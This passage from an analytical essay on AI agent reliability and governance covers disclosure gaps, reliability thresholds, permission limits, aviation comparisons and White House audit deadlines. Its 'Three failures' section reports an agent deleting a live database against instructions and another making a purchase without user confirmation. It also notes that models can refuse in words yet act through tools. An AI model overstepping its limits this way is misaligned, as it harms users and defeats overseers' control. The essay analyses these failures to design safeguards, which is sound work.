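The index records what companies publish, and they may have tested more than they disclose. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found that developers shared far more about what their agents could do than about safety. The two editions used different rules for choosing agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure is improving.

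It is harder to say how much of this is due to missing standards. The four agents with their own safety documents show that a company can publish useful evidence without an agreed format. But 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which concern data security. Suppliers evidently document their products when an established certificate exists and customers expect it. A similar certificate for agent behaviour might therefore improve disclosure, but SOC 2 had commercial demand, and a new standard could easily go unused if no buyers ask for it.

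### Can buyers and regulators compare products?

The evidence is strongest for the claim about comparison. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one basic setting, and only nine of the 30 agents in the index had any reported capability benchmark. HubSpot, for example, names the outside company that tested the security of its Breeze agents but gives no methods or results, so a buyer comparing Breeze with a competitor can't tell how well it did.

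Better reporting would solve only part of the problem, because customers often change the agent they buy. On many business platforms, the customer writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product that neither the platform nor the customer fully controls. A supplier could therefore publish a high score for a configuration that no customer uses.

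A firm can also compare agents without a shared standard. The refund firm gave its candidates the same requests and graded them in the same way. That took staff time, a copy of the order system and hundreds of past cases. A small shop may not have these, and a regulator couldn't repeat the exercise for every agent and every use. A shared method would help small shops and regulators most.

### Three failures and their remedies

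*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* opens with three well-known failures and attributes them to a gap between internal assessments and behaviour in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Better evaluation might have helped in all three cases, but it would not have been the best remedy in every one.

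Suppose a coding agent deletes a live database in one session out of every 1,000. A test of 100 sessions would have about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 sessions. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database prevents the loss, even if nobody has measured how often it would occur. A developer who saw the failure in a test would still need that restriction, because the agent had already ignored an instruction.

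Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer four questions for deciding whether software should enforce a rule while an agent is running:

- Can the software see the action before or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough for a program to apply?
- Is there time to intervene without defeating the purpose of the task?
- Would the records later show what happened?

If the answer to the first three questions is yes, the rule is a candidate for a block or an approval step. The fourth matters most when prevention is imperfect and somebody has to reconstruct the event. For deleting a live database, the answer to all four is yes. Koch and Wellbrock developed the questions from 24 existing sources. They are a sensible checklist, but Koch and Wellbrock did not test them in a deployment, and their benefit has not yet been measured. One of the sources found that a model that refuses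 a harmful request in words may still carry it out with a tool, which supports the general approach.

The Operator purchase shows why both remedies are needed. The system should block payment until the user confirms it, and testers should try to get purchases through without confirmation, because the block protects users only if the agent can't bypass it.

Tighter permissions would have done little to prevent the New York chatbot's failure, because its job was to give advice and a simple program can't reliably decide whether advice is lawful. Legal experts could have checked its answers to common questions before launch. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a failure that better evaluation could have prevented.

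The teams in Pan and colleagues' study already rely heavily on limiting agents' permissions. Some of their agents can read a live system but not change it. Others work in an isolated copy, or have only the access rights of the employee they are helping. These limits explain how teams can deploy agents whose reliability they can't yet prove, but they also reduce what the agents can do.

The refund firm can sort its risks in the same way. Its payment tool can block a second refund for the same purchase, which would prevent the double payments whatever the agent does. The firm can't write a similar rule to determine whether a photograph shows a damaged chair or a dirty one, so it has to test the agent's judgement.

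### From a pilot to unsupervised use

A reliability threshold is a limit on failures that an agent must meet before it gets more freedom. The firm can work one out by comparing what an employee's check costs with what it prevents:

highest acceptable rate of wrong refunds = cost of checking one refund ÷ loss from one wrong refund

Suppose that it costs $1 of an employee's time to approve a refund the agent has prepared. If a wrong refund loses $200, checking pays for itself only when more than one refund in 200 is wrong. This gives a threshold of 0.5%, the same limit that the firm set before its test. Applying the 3 ÷ n rule from the live trial to other sums gives very different requirements:

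| Loss from one wrong refund | Highest acceptable rate | Requests needed with no wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2% | 150 |
| $200 | 0.5% | 600 |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.002% | 150,000 |

The evidence needed rises in proportion to the possible loss. The firm could therefore let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 on its own after a short trial, raise the cap as results accumulate, and always keep the employee involved in the largest payments. Each step needs results from refunds of the relevant size. A perfect record on $50 water bottles is little evidence of how the agent would handle $1,000 laptops, which give fraudsters more reason to try.

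The calculation assumes that employees catch every mistake and that the firm loses the whole sum. The acceptable rate rises if employees miss some mistakes, because their checks are then worth less, and falls if a wrong refund also loses the firm a customer. Some failures, such as revealing a customer's personal data, have no sensible price, and the firm should prevent them by restricting the agent's permissions.

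The firm also needs a rule for when to take freedom away from the agent. Suppose an employee checks 50 randomly chosen payments each week. If the rate of wrong refunds jumped to 5%, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be about 40%, although 1% is twice the error rate allowed for a $200 refund. Because weekly checks can miss a gradual decline for some time, the firm should add up the results over several weeks and watch for complaints.

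Pan and colleagues' interviews support the firm's rule of retesting after a change of model. Newer models can break agents that worked well, so one team kept older models running alongside the updated ones.

Published standards provide little help with these decisions. Koch and Wellbrock note that existing governance frameworks specify what organisations should control, but not where a running system should check an approval threshold. A standard could usefully specify how to calculate and report such a threshold, but the firm has to derive the number from its own costs.

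### Why aviation is only a partial model

People who want thresholds for agents look to aviation because it ties each target to the consequences of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Aviation also requires tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration, so a system can't qualify on its performance in good weather alone. Agent developers could adopt both principles now.

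Aviation's method of showing that it has met its targets is much harder to copy. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing a rate below one catastrophe per billion hours through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or over 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely largely on analysing the design and how its parts could fail. This is easier when the parts behave predictably, and US rules require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result.

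Engineers have much less to analyse in an agent. The same request can produce different actions on different days, and nobody can list all the ways a large language model might misread an email. The supplier may also replace the model without warning. Customers can be dishonest too, and unlike turbulence they learn from earlier attempts, so a trick that works once will spread.

Holding every agent to an aviation safety target would keep useful agents out of low-risk work, such as small refunds. Aviation's methods suit the ordinary software around an agent better than they suit its model. A firm can analyse and test a payment tool that enforces a $50 cap much more thoroughly than it can test the model that decides whom to pay.

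### The White House audit deadlines

Outside audits of the leading AI developers in the United States now have a timetable. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

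On 3 December, the White House announced dates for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members check that it is keeping to the accord |

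The companies' announced commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish and specify no tests, number of runs or pass mark. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House describing these as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". If each company writes its own standards, six auditors could reach favourable conclusions that nobody can compare. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and practices, so this may improve.

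Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could, for instance, assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them. But the objection can be checked against the announced commitments, which contain no such rules.

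Desai mentions a certification closer to what the refund firm needs. The American accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC have combined the SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeated tests are better than a single one, though a supplier could still change its model the day after passing.

Even a rigorous audit under the accord would cover only part of the refund firm's system. The accord concerns frontier models, the most advanced ones, and the developer's controls over them. The firm's agent also depends on the supplier's scaffold and on the firm's own policy and payment tool. An auditor could correctly report that a developer monitors its model well even though an agent built on that model pays some customers twice.
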